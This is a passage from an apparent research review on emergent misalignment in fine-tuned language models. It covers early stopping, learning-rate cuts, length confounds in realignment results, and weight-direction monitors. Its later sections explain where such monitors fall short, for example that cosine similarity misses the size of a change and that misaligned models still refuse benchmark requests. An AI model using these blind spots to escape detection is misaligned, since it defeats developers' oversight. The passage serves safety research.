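| Qwen3-235B, two seeds | 24 and 12 | 97% and 75% |
| Qwen3-30B base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |

Most models had almost finished learning the task before they became measurably misaligned. The two Qwen3-235B runs show that a developer can't know the right step in advance and so would have to test alignment at every checkpoint. Even a checkpoint that isn't significantly worse than its control may be slightly worse.

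Stopping early failed when the training data was closer to what the test measured. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models did worse on the alignment test, and no checkpoint avoided the decline while keeping 90% of the task performance. In two of the coding runs, truthfulness also fell before the model had learned much of the task.

For GPT-4o, whose intermediate checkpoints customers can't access, Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. The alignment gap fell from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. Like scaling down the weight change, using a smaller learning rate usually leaves the weights closer to the original.

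Whether it is better to stop training early or scale down the weight difference depends on the path that training takes. Suppose training first moves the weights from (0, 0) to (1, 0), which teaches the task, and then to (1, 1), which causes misalignment. Stopping at (1, 0) keeps all of the task change and none of the harmful change. Halving the final weight difference gives (0.5, 0.5), which keeps half of each. If training instead went straight to (1, 1), the checkpoints and the scaled models would be the same, and stopping early would have no advantage. The late onset of misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 could come from a curved path, or from a straight path where misalignment appears only past a threshold. Plotting task performance against alignment for both the checkpoints and scaled versions of the final model would distinguish these explanations.

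In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tune and found no strong runs with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This finding can be compatible with the early-stopping results, because a model may reliably write insecure code long before its training loss stops falling. But it suggests that a developer who wants the lowest possible loss may have to accept some misalignment. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that a method for blocking emergent misalignment worked for one pass through the data, but that misalignment returned when training continued, even with the constraints still in place.

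### When answer length explains the result

Some apparent changes in alignment come from superficial features of the training data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage made the model misaligned. The second appeared to fix this, since misalignment fell sharply after about 40 safe examples and the model stayed aligned through the third stage.

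However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the realigned model again. A steering direction built from good and bad answers has the same problem, because subtracting one fine-tune from the other cancels only what they have in common. If the good answers are longer, part of the weight difference will make the model write more.

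Including or excluding refusals can also change the measured rate of emergent misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) excludes them from the total. If 10 of 100 responses are misaligned and 50 are refusals, the rate is 20%, compared with 10% if refusals are included.

Rao and colleagues also tested their models on StrongREJECT, a set of directly harmful requests, and saw no strong sign of misalignment. Emergent misalignment mostly means harmful answers to harmless questions, so a model can have it and still refuse harmful requests. The refusal rate could therefore stay flat along a line in weight space even as the model becomes badly misaligned.

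### Detecting misalignment from the weights

If misaligned fine-tunes move the weights in a recognizable direction, a developer could look for that direction during training instead of testing the model's behavior. Schreiber and Goldstein credit Fierro and Roger with showing that this can work. With Δ for the weight change so far and m for a known misalignment direction, the warning signal is the cosine similarity

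Δ · m / (‖Δ‖ ‖m‖).

It needs no prompts or judge, and a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. But Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the evidence is limited to models with about 7 billion parameters. In their own experiments, insecure code caused consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters.

The choice of m matters a great deal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses as m the gradient of a misalignment score at the original weights, which is the direction that raises the score fastest at first. Three fine-tunes that caused misalignment had cosine similarities with it of only 0.0028 to 0.0037. These values are several hundred times larger than chance would give in 10 billion dimensions, but a first training step on harmless chat had a higher similarity, so a value far above chance isn't a warning sign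 by itself. Bao and colleagues had much better results when they compared updates with finished fine-tunes of known type, probably because a long training run moves far from its first gradient.

Earlier work found that the LoRA weights change direction sharply when a model becomes misaligned. Rao and colleagues saw such a change about 200 steps into the first round of risky training but not in the later rounds, so it didn't consistently track the model's behavior.

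Training can also undo a behavior without reversing the weight change that caused it. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, either to remove refusal or to make answers shorter, and then trained them further on ordinary data. The training partly undid the new behavior but reversed only 0.4% of the weight edit on average. If fine-tuning can undo safety training in the same way, comparing the fine-tuning weight change with the reverse of the alignment change could miss it.

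Cosine similarity also doesn't measure the size of a change. On the line from an aligned model to a misaligned one, every blend has the same cosine similarity with the misalignment direction, whether α is 0.05 or 1. The projection Δ · m / ‖m‖ grows with α, but using it as a warning requires behavioral tests to find how far this particular model can move before its behavior changes.
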